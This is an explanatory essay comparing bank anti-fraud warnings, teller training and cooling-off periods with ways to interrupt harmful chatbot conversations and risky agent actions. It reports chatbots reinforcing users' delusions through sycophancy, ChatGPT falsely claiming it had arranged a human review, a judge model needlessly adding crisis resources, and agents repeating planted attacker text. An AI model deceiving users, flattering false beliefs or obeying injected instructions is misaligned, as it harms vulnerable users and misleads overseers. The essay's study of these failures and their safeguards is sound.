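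Akesson and colleagues suggest that people may need a reminder that they can cancel, and an easy way to do it, more than they need further information about fraud. Open Banking suggests that targeted warnings alone failed because they were not convincing enough. These explanations are compatible, since a weak warning may still be enough to make someone press a cancel button that is already in front of them.

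The best design worked on all three frauds. The share of people who fell for the laptop fraud, the most tempting of the three, dropped from 33% to 5%. For the kitchen and tax bill frauds, the share dropped from about 16% to 3%. Behavioural messages had no detectable effect on the tax fraud, perhaps because people feared the tax office more than losing the money. For the laptop fraud, combining messages with targeted warnings raised fraudulent payments by 8 percentage points, for no obvious reason.

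### The cost in honest payments

Exit buttons also reduced the share of honest payments that people completed, by 14 percentage points with standard warnings and 15 with targeted ones. Since these drops were so similar, the buttons probably appeared on safe payments as well as risky ones. With the best design, the share completed was only 7 points lower than in the control, because targeting offset part of the loss.

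Akesson and colleagues point out that the 81% fall in fraud is much larger than the 12% fall in honest payments. But one in three payments in the experiment was fraudulent, compared with about 1 in 10,000 in Ireland. If the same percentage falls held among a million payments at the Irish fraud rate, the design would stop 81 frauds and about 120,000 honest payments, or roughly 1,500 honest payments for every fraud. If each lost honest payment cost £10, preventing an average fraud loss of £2,300 would cost about £15,000.

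The result changes if the bank shows the whole design, including the exit buttons, only on payments its software has flagged. The detector in the earlier example flagged 80 frauds and 9,999 honest payments. The design would then stop about 65 frauds and 1,200 honest payments, or 18 honest payments for every fraud. At £10 for each honest payment stopped, that is well worth the cost. A bank that wants to copy the experiment should therefore show both the warnings and the exit buttons only on flagged payments.

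These sums probably overstate the cost. The instructions told participants that some payments might be fraudulent, and even the control group refused 43% of the honest ones, a higher share than any bank's customers refuse. Real customers who save an honest payment for later can also send it the next morning.

The accuracy of the targeting mattered less than one might expect. Participants whose app wrongly flagged honest payments as risky fell for fraud about as often as those whose app made no mistakes, and their completion rate for honest payments was about 3 percentage points lower. Participants didn't seem to mind the extra steps. Of those who used the app with all three changes, 72% said they would prefer it to their own bank's, compared with 68% in the control group.

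### What the simulation leaves out

Nobody in the experiment was trying to talk the participants into anything, and they had no promise of secrecy to keep or earlier payments to justify. The team chose scams that it could recreate online without phone calls or meetings, so the results provide little evidence about romance scams. A fraudster may have coached a victim to ignore the warning, and a victim who believes that the bank's staff are corrupt is unlikely to press a button that calls the bank.

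The stakes were also tiny. In the example tax task in Open Banking, the bill was £1,345.90. Paying an honest bill earned 67p, cancelling one cost £5, and paying a fraudster cost £1.35. Someone who cared only about the money should have paid unless they were at least 81% sure of fraud, ignoring the rule that nobody could finish below zero. People who cancelled on a mild suspicion were following ordinary caution rather than the rewards, and it is hard to know how they would act with their own savings at risk.

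Another weakness is that 44% of those recruited did not finish. The eight groups were still almost equal in size and similar in age, sex and income, so the designs probably did not drive people away at different rates. But people who abandon a survey halfway may also tend to skip warnings.

The experiment is most convincing for purchase scams, which are short and involve little personal attachment. It may also apply to victims who already have doubts. *Scam alert* (Martin, 2026) cites research by the Australian bank CommBank, which found that 30% of scam victims suspected fraud but went ahead anyway. An easy way to stop could help these victims, but it offers much less to those who have no doubts.

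### Habituation, timing and placement

Habituation is the loss of attention to a warning that people see often. Akesson and colleagues tested for it by comparing people who encountered the fraud in the first of three tasks with people who encountered it in the third. Behavioural messages lowered the share who paid by 8 percentage points when the fraud came first, but did not lower it when the fraud came third. Targeted warnings with exit buttons lowered the share in both cases, from 27% to 5% in the first task and from 18% to 1% in the third.

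The paper describes the exit buttons as growing stronger, since the first drop was 81% and the second 94%. In percentage points, though, the effect shrank from 22 to 17, because participants had become warier by the third task whichever app they used. The apparent fading of the messages' effect is also uncertain, because each estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 8-point gap between them could be partly chance. Three tasks averaging seven minutes each also cannot show whether a warning keeps working when a customer sees it every week for a year.

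The review for the Payment Systems Regulator describes "muscle memory", in which people click through a familiar screen without reading it. Researchers have demonstrated this in other settings, and the review says it could also occur in payments. It recommends showing fewer warnings, aiming them at risky payments and removing them from safe ones. This advice draws partly on the Akesson experiment, so it does not independently support that experiment's findings. The review also reports that nudges, small changes in how a choice appears, have sometimes had only small effects in practice or failed when other researchers repeated the tests.

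The timing of a warning may matter as much as its wording. By the time customers reach the payment screen, some have already committed themselves and want to get the unpleasant part over with. The review therefore raises the possibility of warning people earlier, on the marketplace or messaging service where the fraudster found them, which a bank cannot do alone.

Splitting a warning between two places may also be unwise. In a second experiment, Open Banking tested payments that begin in another company's app and finish in the bank's. About 20% of participants fell for fraud when the bank's app both checked the payee's name and showed the fraud warning, compared with 26% when the other company's app checked the name and the bank's app showed the warning. That result comes from 1,478 people, about half the planned sample.

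A trial in Ireland should help to separate the effects of different messages. Gulesci (2024), in *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, registered a plan to assign 3,000 people to an ordinary payment app or to one of three versions with an extra screen just before confirmation. The extra screen shows general advice on fraud, advice about the particular scam, or a visual warning with little text. The registry entry, last updated in January 2025, contains no results. The plan does not mention exit buttons, so the trial may test only the part of the design that did worse in Britain. The smallest difference the trial can detect is about 3.5 points, only just below the 4-point effect of Akesson's behavioural messages.

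### Abandoned payments at National Australia Bank

Banks publish far larger numbers than any experiment. National Australia Bank (NAB) began showing alerts during payments in March 2023. iTnews' *NAB prompts lead customers to reconsider $50m in payments* explains that when a customer enters a new payee, the app runs a check through the bank's fraud software and shows a message if the payment looks out of place. In the first 15 weeks, customers abandoned 12% of the payments that prompted an alert, worth about A$290,000 a day, according to NAB (2023). The bank's headline figure of A$270 million was the value of all the payments that prompted an alert, and customers went ahead with most of them.

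By mid-2024, customers had abandoned more than A$100 million in payments since the launch (NAB, *Customers abandon more than $100m in possible scam payments*). They abandoned A$195 million in the six months from October 2024 to March 2025, when the bank sent almost a million alerts (NAB, 2025).

Part of that rise is hard to explain. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* reports A$22.5 million for November 2024 and A$26 million for December, the highest month of that year. For the six-month total to reach A$195 million, the first three months of 2025 must have averaged at least A$40 million a month. More alerts, more scams or a different way of counting could each explain the jump, but we can't tell which from the totals alone.

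The A$195 million is the value of payments that NAB customers abandoned, which NAB defines as deciding not to proceed after making enquiries or reviewing the details. NAB does not describe this total as fraud prevented, and it separately reports stopping or recovering A$48 million in scam payments over the same six months. Some of the customers who abandoned payments were surely dealing with scammers. Others had mistyped an account number, lost patience with a legitimate payment or changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the alert. A victim determined to pay may also have abandoned the payment at NAB and sent the money through another bank.

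Another Australian figure suggests how large the difference could be. Since July 2025, the country's banks have checked whether the name a customer enters matches the account. One bank's customers abandoned more than 450,000 payments after a mismatch, according to the Australian Banking Association's *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026). Just over 10,000 of those payments, about 1 in 45, were going to accounts listed on the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange, through which banks and police share intelligence. The true share of scams is probably higher, since new scam accounts take time to reach the list, but many of the other payments may have been legitimate ones to people whose accounts are in a different name.

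Even a payment to a known criminal's account does not count as prevented if the customer would have stopped anyway. With the mock app's best design, 96 of every 100 participants refused the fraudulent payment, but 78 of every 100 also refused it in the control app, so the design accounts for 18 of the 96 refusals.

To get an equivalent figure, a bank would have to withhold its alert from a random sample of flagged payments and compare the losses that customers later report. Few banks would want to explain to a fraud victim why they withheld the alert. Banks could instead compare two versions of the alert, such as one with exit buttons and one without, so that every flagged customer still gets a warning.

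### Break reminders and statutory notices

Chatbot companies have begun with the simplest kind of warning, a timed one. OpenAI announced break reminders for ChatGPT in August 2025, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. During a long session, OpenAI shows users a box asking whether this is a good time for a break, with buttons that at launch read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI did not publish the interval and said it would keep adjusting when the reminders appear. In December 2024, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced a notice that appears after an hour-long session. About a year later, it closed open-ended chats to under-18s.

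Two American states require periodic notices. New York's law on AI companions (chatbots that simulate a continuing relationship) took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. The opening notice is required only once a day. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

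California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 and also sets a three-hour interval, but only for users the operator knows are minors. The notice must suggest a break and state that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

OpenAI's announcement gave no figures on how many people take the break, or whether those who do are better off. The nearest measurement comes from social media. TikTok gives teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they can pass by entering a code. Internal documents from a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky show that the limit cut average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, as NPR reported in October 2024. Watching videos is different from confiding in a chatbot, but such a small drop gives little reason to expect much from similar prompts elsewhere.

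### Timers compared with targeted exits

A timed reminder has most of the features of the warnings that did badly in the mock app. It appears whether or not anything is wrong, so a programmer and a person in a delusion see the same box. A notice every three hours could have interrupted Allan Brooks up to 100 times during his 300 hours with ChatGPT, often enough that he could have stopped reading it. Someone who sinks deeper into despair over two hours every night might never see it.

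The wording of the statutory notice is also a problem. Brooks knew that he was talking to software, so a statement that ChatGPT is not human would not have changed his belief in the discovery. The notice also does not correct a user who thinks that the chatbot is conscious, because a conscious machine would still not be human. It could help a child or a confused person who does not realize that they are talking to software.

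The buttons ChatGPT launched with also fell short of the design that worked in the mock app, because neither "Keep chatting" nor "This was helpful" gives the user somewhere else to go. The closest equivalent to that design would be a message that appears when a classifier finds warning signs, with buttons to save the conversation until tomorrow, contact a person, or ask the user's question in a new chat with no stored memories. The company should write the message rather than have the model generate it.

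A chat has no payment screen, so the company needs another cue for when to show this. Brooks repeatedly asked whether any of it was real, and those questions could have been the cue. Each one expressed doubt, as the CommBank victims felt before going ahead anyway, and a program could recognise many such questions. A button offering a second opinion might have led him weeks earlier to an answer like the one he finally got from Gemini.

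The effect would probably be smaller in an AI chat than in the mock app. Cancelling a payment protects the customer's money, but a user who closes a chat still holds the belief and can reopen the chat a minute later. A button that only ends the session could harm someone thinking of suicide by removing the only company they have that night, so for that user the button has to lead to another person.

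Chatbot companies are better placed than banks to find out which warnings work, because they have hundreds of millions of users and can see what happens next in the conversation. A company could randomly give flagged users either a timed reminder or a targeted message with exit buttons, then compare how often the delusional or suicidal talk continues. This would miss what users do after they leave, including moving to another chatbot, so the company would also need to follow up with users who agree to it.

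The payment design needs little adaptation for agents. Before an agent deletes a database, for example, its software can show the owner the exact action, with buttons to cancel it, postpone it or ask someone else. If an agent asks for approval too often, its owner may start to agree without looking, so these requests should also be reserved for actions that carry real risk.

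## Trained bank staff and scripted conversations

A bank clerk is harder to dismiss than an on-screen warning, which a customer can close without answering. The clerk can ask a second question when the first answer sounds wrong, and can look something up while the customer waits. Banks train branch and call-centre staff for these conversations, and a case from Ohio shows most of the steps.

### What tellers learn to do

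One June, a woman in her sixties asked for $15,000 in cash at a Fifth Third Bank branch in Columbus to buy her husband a boat. She was visibly shaken and turned down both a cashier's check and a wire transfer. According to AARP, the branch manager, India Pitts, recognised warning signs she had learned from BankSafe, AARP's free online course for front-line staff.

Those signs match the list in the Federal Reserve's *Customer Conversations for Scam Mitigation*, a voluntary guide for American banks. It advises staff to watch for unusual payment requests, urgency, secrecy, strong emotion and offers that seem too good to be true. None of these proves fraud, since people buying a house can also be emotional and in a hurry. Pitts also had the customer's history, and the customer had not made a withdrawal like this before.

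Pitts took the woman into a private office. Privacy makes it easier to admit something embarrassing, and the move also slows things down. The Federal Reserve's guide suggests telling customers they can take all the time they need.

Staff then ask open questions, such as what the payment is for. Cover stories usually lack detail, and the woman could give none about the boat. After 20 minutes she began to tell the real story. A man claiming to be a county sheriff had told her that she faced arrest for missing jury duty. Two others, posing as a police captain and a judge, had joined the call and told her to pay a bond by feeding the cash into a cryptocurrency kiosk in a shop.

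The next step is to check the story against facts. Pitts asked why the police would want cash put into a kiosk, and had the woman fetch her phone from the car, where the caller had been on hold for 40 minutes. At a Chase branch in Scarsdale, New York, a teller named Battista checked a customer's story using only the bank's records. The customer, who was 81, wanted to move money into an account that a caller had supposedly opened for her. IBTimes UK's *81-Year-Old Outsmarts 'Chase Bank' Scammers After Being Told To Withdraw $9,000* recounts that Battista found no account in her name, asked for the number and discovered that the account belonged to a man. The caller was still on the line, and Battista told the customer to hang up.

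Pitts also told her customer what kind of scam this was, and put her in touch with the bank's fraud department and the local police. Even then the woman was only "99.9 percent sure" it was a scam. She fully accepted it only after she visited the police station and officers confirmed that there was no warrant. The bank opened new accounts for her because she couldn't remember what information she had given away.

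Under Britain's Banking Protocol, staff who still suspect fraud after talking to a customer can make an emergency call to the police, who come to the branch. UK Finance describes a call in April 2025 about two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and returned to withdraw another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who had followed the customers to the bank and were waiting outside in a van.

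Surrey Police say that officers sometimes visit customers at home, and that the scheme now also covers telephone and online banking. That extension has been slow, and the consumer group Which? reported in *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* that it appeared to have stalled.

### The BankSafe pilot

The best-known evidence that such training works comes from a six-month pilot of BankSafe, with 1,816 employees in nearly 500 branches of 82 banks and credit unions. The course put employees in the role of a teller and used videos of real cases. Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology compared employees who took it with a control group. AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* reports that trained employees saved customers an average of $865 each, compared with $70 for the control group. The trained employees also reported more than four times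 as many suspected incidents.

In Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report*, trained bank staff saved 12 times more money per employee than untrained staff, and 16 times more in total. The total ratio is higher because more employees were trained than untrained. Dividing each group's total by its average implies about 1,040 trained employees and about 780 untrained ones, so the ratio per employee is the fairer comparison.

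Both ratios may depend heavily on one customer. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that one customer in the pilot avoided losing $500,000. If the totals include that case, it must belong to the trained group, because the control group's total was only $54,384. That one case would then make up 55% of the money the trained employees saved.

| | Trained | Control | Ratio |
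|---|---|---|---|
| Saved per employee | $865 | $70 | 12.4 |
| Saved in total | $900,915 | $54,384 | 16.6 |
| Per employee, without the $500,000 case | $385 | $70 | 5.5 |
| In total, without the $500,000 case | $400,915 | $54,384 | 7.4 |

Removing the largest case from only one group is somewhat unfair, since the control group may also have had a large case. But a result that falls by more than half when one customer is excluded is a poor guide to what another bank should expect. The number of incidents reported is less sensitive to a single case.

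AARP and Virginia Tech's summaries do not say that employees were randomly assigned to the training. AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds* describes the comparison group as employees who "didn't complete the training". If keen employees or busy branches were more likely to complete it, they might have saved more money even without the training. The course also teaches people to report what they see, so trained employees may have recorded incidents that others handled but didn't write down.

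The pilot provides less evidence about scams by strangers. A family member was the culprit in 70% of the cases in which employees saved money, and most of the training covered culprits the victim knows. Questioning a customer whose nephew is standing at the counter is a different task from questioning one who believes the police are on the phone.

AARP nevertheless estimates that BankSafe-trained organisations have saved customers $400 million since the programme began. It bases this figure on self-reported account data and the average loss prevented in the 2019 pilot study. If that average includes the $500,000 case, the estimate probably overvalues every later intervention.

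A randomised trial outside banking offers some support for this kind of training. In *Educating novice practitioners to detect elder financial abuse*, Harries, Davies and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 154 health and social care students either to learn how experts weigh the signs of abuse or to keep judging cases without that training. A later analysis of the same trial, *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, reports that the training improved the students' decisions. But the students judged written cases, so the trial did not test their decisions when someone was lying to them.

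Training probably makes bank staff notice and report more. How much money it saves is uncertain, but even excluding the large case, trained employees each saved $315 more over six months. That would easily cover the cost of an hour's training if the training caused the difference.

### What the Banking Protocol's totals can show

The Banking Protocol is far larger than the BankSafe pilot, but it has no comparison group. UK Finance credits it with preventing £58.8 million of fraud in 2025, through 12,034 emergency calls that led to 136 arrests. That is about £4,900 per call and one arrest for every 90 calls. Since its launch in 2016, the scheme has produced more than 81,000 calls, 1,662 arrests and £433 million in reported savings.

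The figures have changed little in recent years. In 2022 the scheme prevented £55.5 million of fraud through 11,643 calls, according to Credit Connect's *£55m of fraud prevented by rapid response scheme* (2023). Calls have risen by 3% since then, but arrests have fallen from 197 to 136. This could mean that more of the criminals are abroad or online and fewer are waiting outside the bank.

The totals show that branch staff regularly become suspicious enough to call the police, and that a typical call concerns several thousand pounds. They don't show how much customers would have lost without the scheme. Some customers would have changed their minds anyway, and others may have gone to a different bank the next day. The totals could also understate the savings, because stopping one payment in a romance scam may prevent later ones.

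UK Finance doesn't report how many calls were about legitimate payments, and the totals don't include victims whom staff questioned and then allowed to pay. To measure the scheme's effect, researchers would need to compare areas that adopted it at different times, or follow customers for some months after the call.

### How coached victims get past the questions

The customers missing from those totals often take their complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British banks and their customers. One of them, Nadia, went to her branch to move her savings because a fraudster had told her they were under threat. Staff knew her well and could see the transfers were out of character, so they went through the bank's script on scams. According to the Ombudsman, they asked whether she was acting on someone else's instructions, among other questions. The fraudster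 had given her a cover story, and she got through every question.

The Federal Reserve's guide suggests almost the same question, whether anyone is guiding the customer to send the payment. The question may well help if the customer hasn't been warned to expect it, but a fraudster can learn a bank's script from previous victims and prepare the next one for it. Nadia also recalled being so anxious that she barely took in what the staff said. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Customer was asked to transfer money as her account was under threat* concludes that banks can't necessarily rely on customers' answers, because a fraudster may be controlling them.

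Some victims lie without any coaching. A couple who had banked with NatWest for 40 years went to a branch with the scammer listening on a mobile phone in the husband's pocket. They told the Financial Ombudsman Service that they thought they had made up a reason for the payments on the spot, knowing the scammer could hear. The wife later realised what had happened, but by then the money had gone.

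Naming the type of scam can also fail. Lloyds told the Financial Ombudsman Service that another customer, Mr W, gave plausible answers even after staff described the scam he was falling for. He may not have recognised his own situation in the description, or the fraudster may have told him to expect it.

This kind of concealment is common in romance fraud. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined 60 confirmed cases at six banks and payment firms, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. TechRepublic's *UK Banks Pressed to Act as Romance Scams Cost Victims £100m* reports that in 42% of them, victims hid the real purpose of the payment when staff asked. Because the FCA chose cases in which people had lost money, the figure doesn't show how often staff detect a false explanation.

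Staff can get around a rehearsed answer by asking for details that the fraudster didn't think to supply, as Pitts did about the boat. They can also find out whether somebody is still on the phone, and compare what the customer said on different days. One bank's staff let a customer, Mr G, withdraw £64,000 for what he called an investment. They learned only later that he had tried to take out £12,000 in cash at the branch the day before.

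That bank told the Financial Ombudsman Service that it would use the Banking Protocol only for customers who seemed confused, upset, vulnerable or not themselves. It said customers already complained about its questions, and that if it used the scheme for every unusual withdrawal, the authorities would criticise it and might lose confidence in it. The concern is reasonable, but Mr G appeared to be of sound mind, and a rule that depends on visible distress will miss a victim who is calm because he believes the story.

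JPMorgan Chase has tried to change what scammed customers believe. It hired a behavioural scientist, Elizabeth Huppert, who studied customers' calls with scammers and found that the criminals often condition people to distrust their bank. PYMNTS's *Bank Tellers Play Detective in Face of Rising Fraud* (2026) quotes her as saying, "I'm trying to lower the trust in the scammer." She also wants to raise trust in the bank enough to create some doubt. Staff may be able to create only a small doubt in one conversation, but it has time to grow if they can also delay the payment.

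### Training a chatbot to change its manner

A chatbot company cannot have a clerk watch every conversation, so it mostly trains the chatbot to respond as a trained bank clerk would. OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, which also included estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis, described the largest effort of this kind at the time. More than 170 mental-health experts helped the company define good replies, write examples and grade the chatbot's replies.

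The replies they wanted sympathise with the user's feelings without accepting the story, which is close to what the Federal Reserve recommends to tellers. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model acknowledges that he is frightened, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, and encourages him to talk to someone.

In OpenAI's automated tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 92%, compared with 27% for the previous version. For suicide and self-harm, the rate rose from 77% to 91%. Clinicians found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o about psychosis and similar conditions, and 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm.

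These are large improvements, but OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model towards it and then marked the model against it. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable, so they could still disagree about replies from a model with a perfect score. OpenAI also measured the quality of the replies, not what happened to the users who read them, so its results are more like BankSafe's test scores than its savings. In the BankSafe pilot, trained employees' scores on a knowledge test improved by 133%, but AARP still needed a separate measure of whether customers kept their money.

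In September 2025, OpenAI also said it would send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a slower model that reasons before replying, whichever model the user had chosen. The study by Hong, Byun and colleagues offers some support for this, because it found that reasoning models held their positions better under pressure.

Routing a conversation to another model resembles a teller fetching a colleague, except that the replacement model receives the same transcript, including everything the first model wrote, and answers under the same name in the same window. Users may not notice the switch, and some who noticed complained that OpenAI had switched models without asking them.

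A handover to a person would be closer to what Pitts did. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT. Chatbots have usually shown a helpline number and left the call to the user. When Allan Brooks asked for human help, ChatGPT falsely told him it had already arranged a review. A company that offers a handover therefore has to make sure the model can't claim to have made one when it hasn't.

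### Correcting course late in a conversation

A teller meets the customer when the scammer's story is already complete. A test that copies this situation has to start in the middle of a bad conversation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, described such a test in *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025). It took real conversations that users had shared as feedback, some of which older versions of Claude had handled poorly, and had newer versions continue them as if the earlier replies were their own.

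In conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental-health struggles, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 70% of the time, up from 36% for Opus 4.1. When researchers tested Opus 4.5 from the beginning of other long conversations, it responded appropriately 86% of the time. The scenarios were different, so the gap only roughly measures how much harder it is to recover from a bad start.

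A similar test for sycophancy went much worse. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of the conversations, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 37%. Anthropic said it had trained Haiku to push back more, which could feel excessive to users. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but the trade-off is the one the bank in Mr G's case described, where customers dislike the questions that would protect some of them.

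Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *'AI Psychosis' in Context*, gave five models the same escalating delusional conversation at three lengths. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse as the conversation grew, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly, apparently because they treated the earlier messages as evidence that something was wrong.

Opus 4.5 therefore did badly on Anthropic's own sycophancy test and well on this one. The conversations and the standards differed, and an obvious delusion may be easier to resist than ordinary flattery. The results suggest that late correction is possible, but that a company shouldn't assume it from good scores on short conversations. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. In May 2026 it reported a further 50% improvement.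 The two figures probably come from different tests, since a score of 95% leaves almost no room for a 50% rise.

### The difficulty of contradicting oneself

Even a model that detects the problem has a disadvantage that no teller has, because it must contradict its own earlier messages. Pitts had never told her customer that the warrant was real, but a chatbot that has called a theory a breakthrough for three weeks must explain why the user should believe today's message over the previous thousand.

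Huppert's approach is difficult to apply to chatbot delusions. A bank can lower trust in the scammer while raising trust in itself, but a chatbot fills both roles. If it persuades the user that its earlier praise was worthless, the user has less reason to trust the correction. A user who prefers the earlier messages may decide that the company has silenced the "real" chatbot, much as a coached victim decides that the cashier is corrupt.

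However, a chatbot can admit its error, which fraudsters almost never do, and an admission from the source of a false belief could be more convincing than a stranger's denial. The chatbot also already has the user's attention, while a clerk has only 20 minutes to gain a customer's. A plain admission such as "I was wrong to call this a discovery" may be enough for someone whose false belief is recent.

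But a user who gets such an admission can argue with it, and models often give way under sustained pressure. Brooks's case also shows that a model may add new falsehoods while appearing to correct itself. So the model should correct itself as early as it can, but in an advanced case the company also needs a way to reach the user other than through the model.

### Who should speak the interruption

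A teller can judge the situation without the fraudster's influence, and the customer can tell the teller's voice apart from the fraudster's. The possible replacements for a teller in an AI session have these two advantages to different degrees.

The cheapest way to get an outside view is to use a model that has seen neither the conversation nor the user's stored profile. Brooks used Gemini this way, and its reply could count as a second opinion because it was plainly a different system.

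However, a fresh model has only the information it is given. A user who leaves out the awkward parts can mislead it, just as a customer with a cover story can mislead bank staff. Removing the history also doesn't fix all of a model's faults. The models that Moore, Mock and colleagues tested often failed to discourage self-harm even without the long history.

A fresh opinion from a model without the conversation history is better suited to delusions than to crises, and it can even be dangerous for users in distress. The model can assess a theory about mathematics without earlier messages, but it may miss evidence that someone is suicidal if that evidence is in what they wrote last week. Without the history, messages from the Ash user who had a private code for self-harm would have looked harmless.

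A second model can instead review the whole transcript, roughly as a fraud department reviews a case when a teller calls. Because it takes no part in the conversation, it has no earlier replies of its own to defend. Hong, Byun and colleagues found that answering from a third person's point of view greatly reduced sycophancy in debates, which is a reason to expect a reviewer to do better than the model under review.

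The reviewer may miss the same problems as the first model if it comes from the same company and had similar training. It can also be consistently wrong, like the judge model that repeatedly recommended adding crisis resources to replies that already contained them. Unless the reviewer's message looks different on the screen, the user will think the chatbot has changed its mind. A short notice in the company's name, stating that a separate system has reviewed the conversation, would avoid this.

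People are the best at reassuring someone, but they are also the hardest to supply. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning. Even if a company could detect them perfectly, giving each one 20 minutes of conversation, the time Pitts needed, would take 400,000 hours a week, or about 10,000 full-time staff. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag 8 million people, and talking to all of them would take about 67,000 staff. Many of the people flagged would also object to a stranger having read their messages.

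Human conversations therefore have to come last, after cheaper steps have reduced the number of cases. A model could review flagged sessions, the company could offer a fresh opinion or a fixed message to most of the users whose cases the model confirms, and a trained person could speak to the few in immediate danger. Relatives and friends could also speak to the user, though involving them has its own risks. The person who takes over also needs something useful to say, and what that is depends on the belief. The police could tell Pitts's customer that there was no warrant, and a mathematician could have told Brooks that his proof failed, but no office can confirm to someone that he is not the messiah. In such cases the aim is probably to get him sleeping and talking to a doctor before anyone argues with him about the belief.

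Interrupting an agent takes less tact, because a program can stop without anyone giving up a cherished belief. When an agent proposes to delete a database or pay an invoice, a reviewing model can compare the exact command with what the owner originally asked for. It should not rely on the agent's explanation, which may repeat an attacker's planted text just as Nadia repeated her cover story. Battista typed in the account number to see whose it was instead of asking the caller, and a reviewer with read-only access to the payee's records or the database could do the same.

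## Cooling-off periods and enforced breaks

Delays that give customers time to reconsider take two forms. A right to cancel lets people commit immediately and back out within a set period, but they have to start the cancellation themselves. A compulsory wait postpones the purchase or payment for everyone, including people who never have second thoughts.

Cooling-off periods and enforced breaks both rest on the idea that people decide differently when they are worked up. The Payment Systems Regulator's review contrasts a "hot" state, in which people choose quickly and impulsively, with a "cool" one, in which they deliberate. According to the review, this distinction led to the compulsory cooling-off periods in British finance contracts.

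Hardly any of the evidence on cooling-off periods and enforced breaks concerns fraud. Studies of doorstep selling come closest, because lawmakers introduced cooling-off rules for those sales partly to protect buyers from salesmen who lied. The research on handguns, gambling and video games covers other impulsive behaviour, and none of it measured whether delays prevented fraud losses.

### The right to cancel a doorstep sale

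The US Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule covers door-to-door sales of more than $25. Sellers must tell buyers that they can cancel within three business days. The rule also covers sales at temporary locations, such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds.

Jeff Sovern's *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014) reports a survey of sellers about how often buyers use their right to cancel. In 2010 his assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses, most of them home-improvement contractors. Only 200 agreed to answer questions, and 155 of those said they gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Of these 155, 35% said customers never cancelled within three days, 29% said fewer than 1% did, and only 3% put the figure at 10% or more.

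These are sellers' own estimates, and nine in ten of the firms did not take part. The survey also included no pure door-to-door sellers, because few were left. Sovern suspects the firms that answered were more conscientious than the rest, in which case their customers had less reason to cancel.

A 1981 survey for the FTC suggests why so few people use the right to cancel. Researchers questioned more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had recently bought something from a salesperson at home, at a party or at work. None had canceled under the rule. Most were happy with their purchase, but 82% had received it only after the three days were over, so they had little chance to become dissatisfied in time to cancel. Among the few dissatisfied buyers who did nothing, 27% said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson.

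Fraud victims have an even worse problem with timing, since some take years to discover the deception. They also need someone to honour the cancellation. At hearings held before the FTC adopted its rule, one witness said he had signed up for magazines to get a salesman out of his house, then tried to cancel and found that the company's office did not exist. A criminal who has received an instant transfer is at least as hard to find, so a delay on a payment has to come before the money leaves.

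A right to cancel can benefit consumers even if few use it. Sovern told Marketplace (2024) that sellers may be offering better deals because buyers can back out, though the right may also do no good. More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered his question about cost said the right had cost them little or nothing. *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies* (Michel and Stenzel, 2019) uses a theoretical model to show that neither a compulsory cooling-off period nor a return policy always leaves consumers better off.

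Buyers seem more likely to cancel when sellers tell them aloud that they have the right to. Among sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller avoided the subject because raising it might "induce a cancellation". Sellers who mention the right may also differ in other ways that affect cancellations. The FTC already requires both spoken and written notice for door-to-door sales.

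Changing the default might do more than offering a right to cancel. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports that customers in Australia who were offered a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they thought the alternative was better. About 30% responded, but only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. An American model law of 1970 proposed something similar for sales away from the shop. Buyers would owe nothing unless they later confirmed the contract in writing, so a compulsory wait would replace the right to cancel.

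### Waiting periods for handguns

The most-studied compulsory wait is the one that some American states impose on people buying a handgun, who typically receive it two to seven days later. Anger and suicidal impulses often pass within that time. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, used every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014 to estimate how many deaths they prevent. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change over the same years in other states, a method called difference-in-differences. Their model was

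ln(r) = α + λ + βW + γB + δ′X + ε

Here r is the rate of gun homicides or suicides in a given state and year. The term α captures lasting differences between states, and λ captures changes that affected every state in the same year. W is 1 if the state had a waiting period and 0 if not, B does the same for background checks, X contains factors such as poverty and alcohol consumption, and ε is the unexplained variation. The coefficient β is the effect of the waiting period. A β of −0.19, for example, means about 17% fewer deaths, because e^−0.19 is roughly 0.83.

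Luca and colleagues estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%. The homicide result held in every version of the model, but the suicide result did not hold when they allowed each state its own long-term trend.

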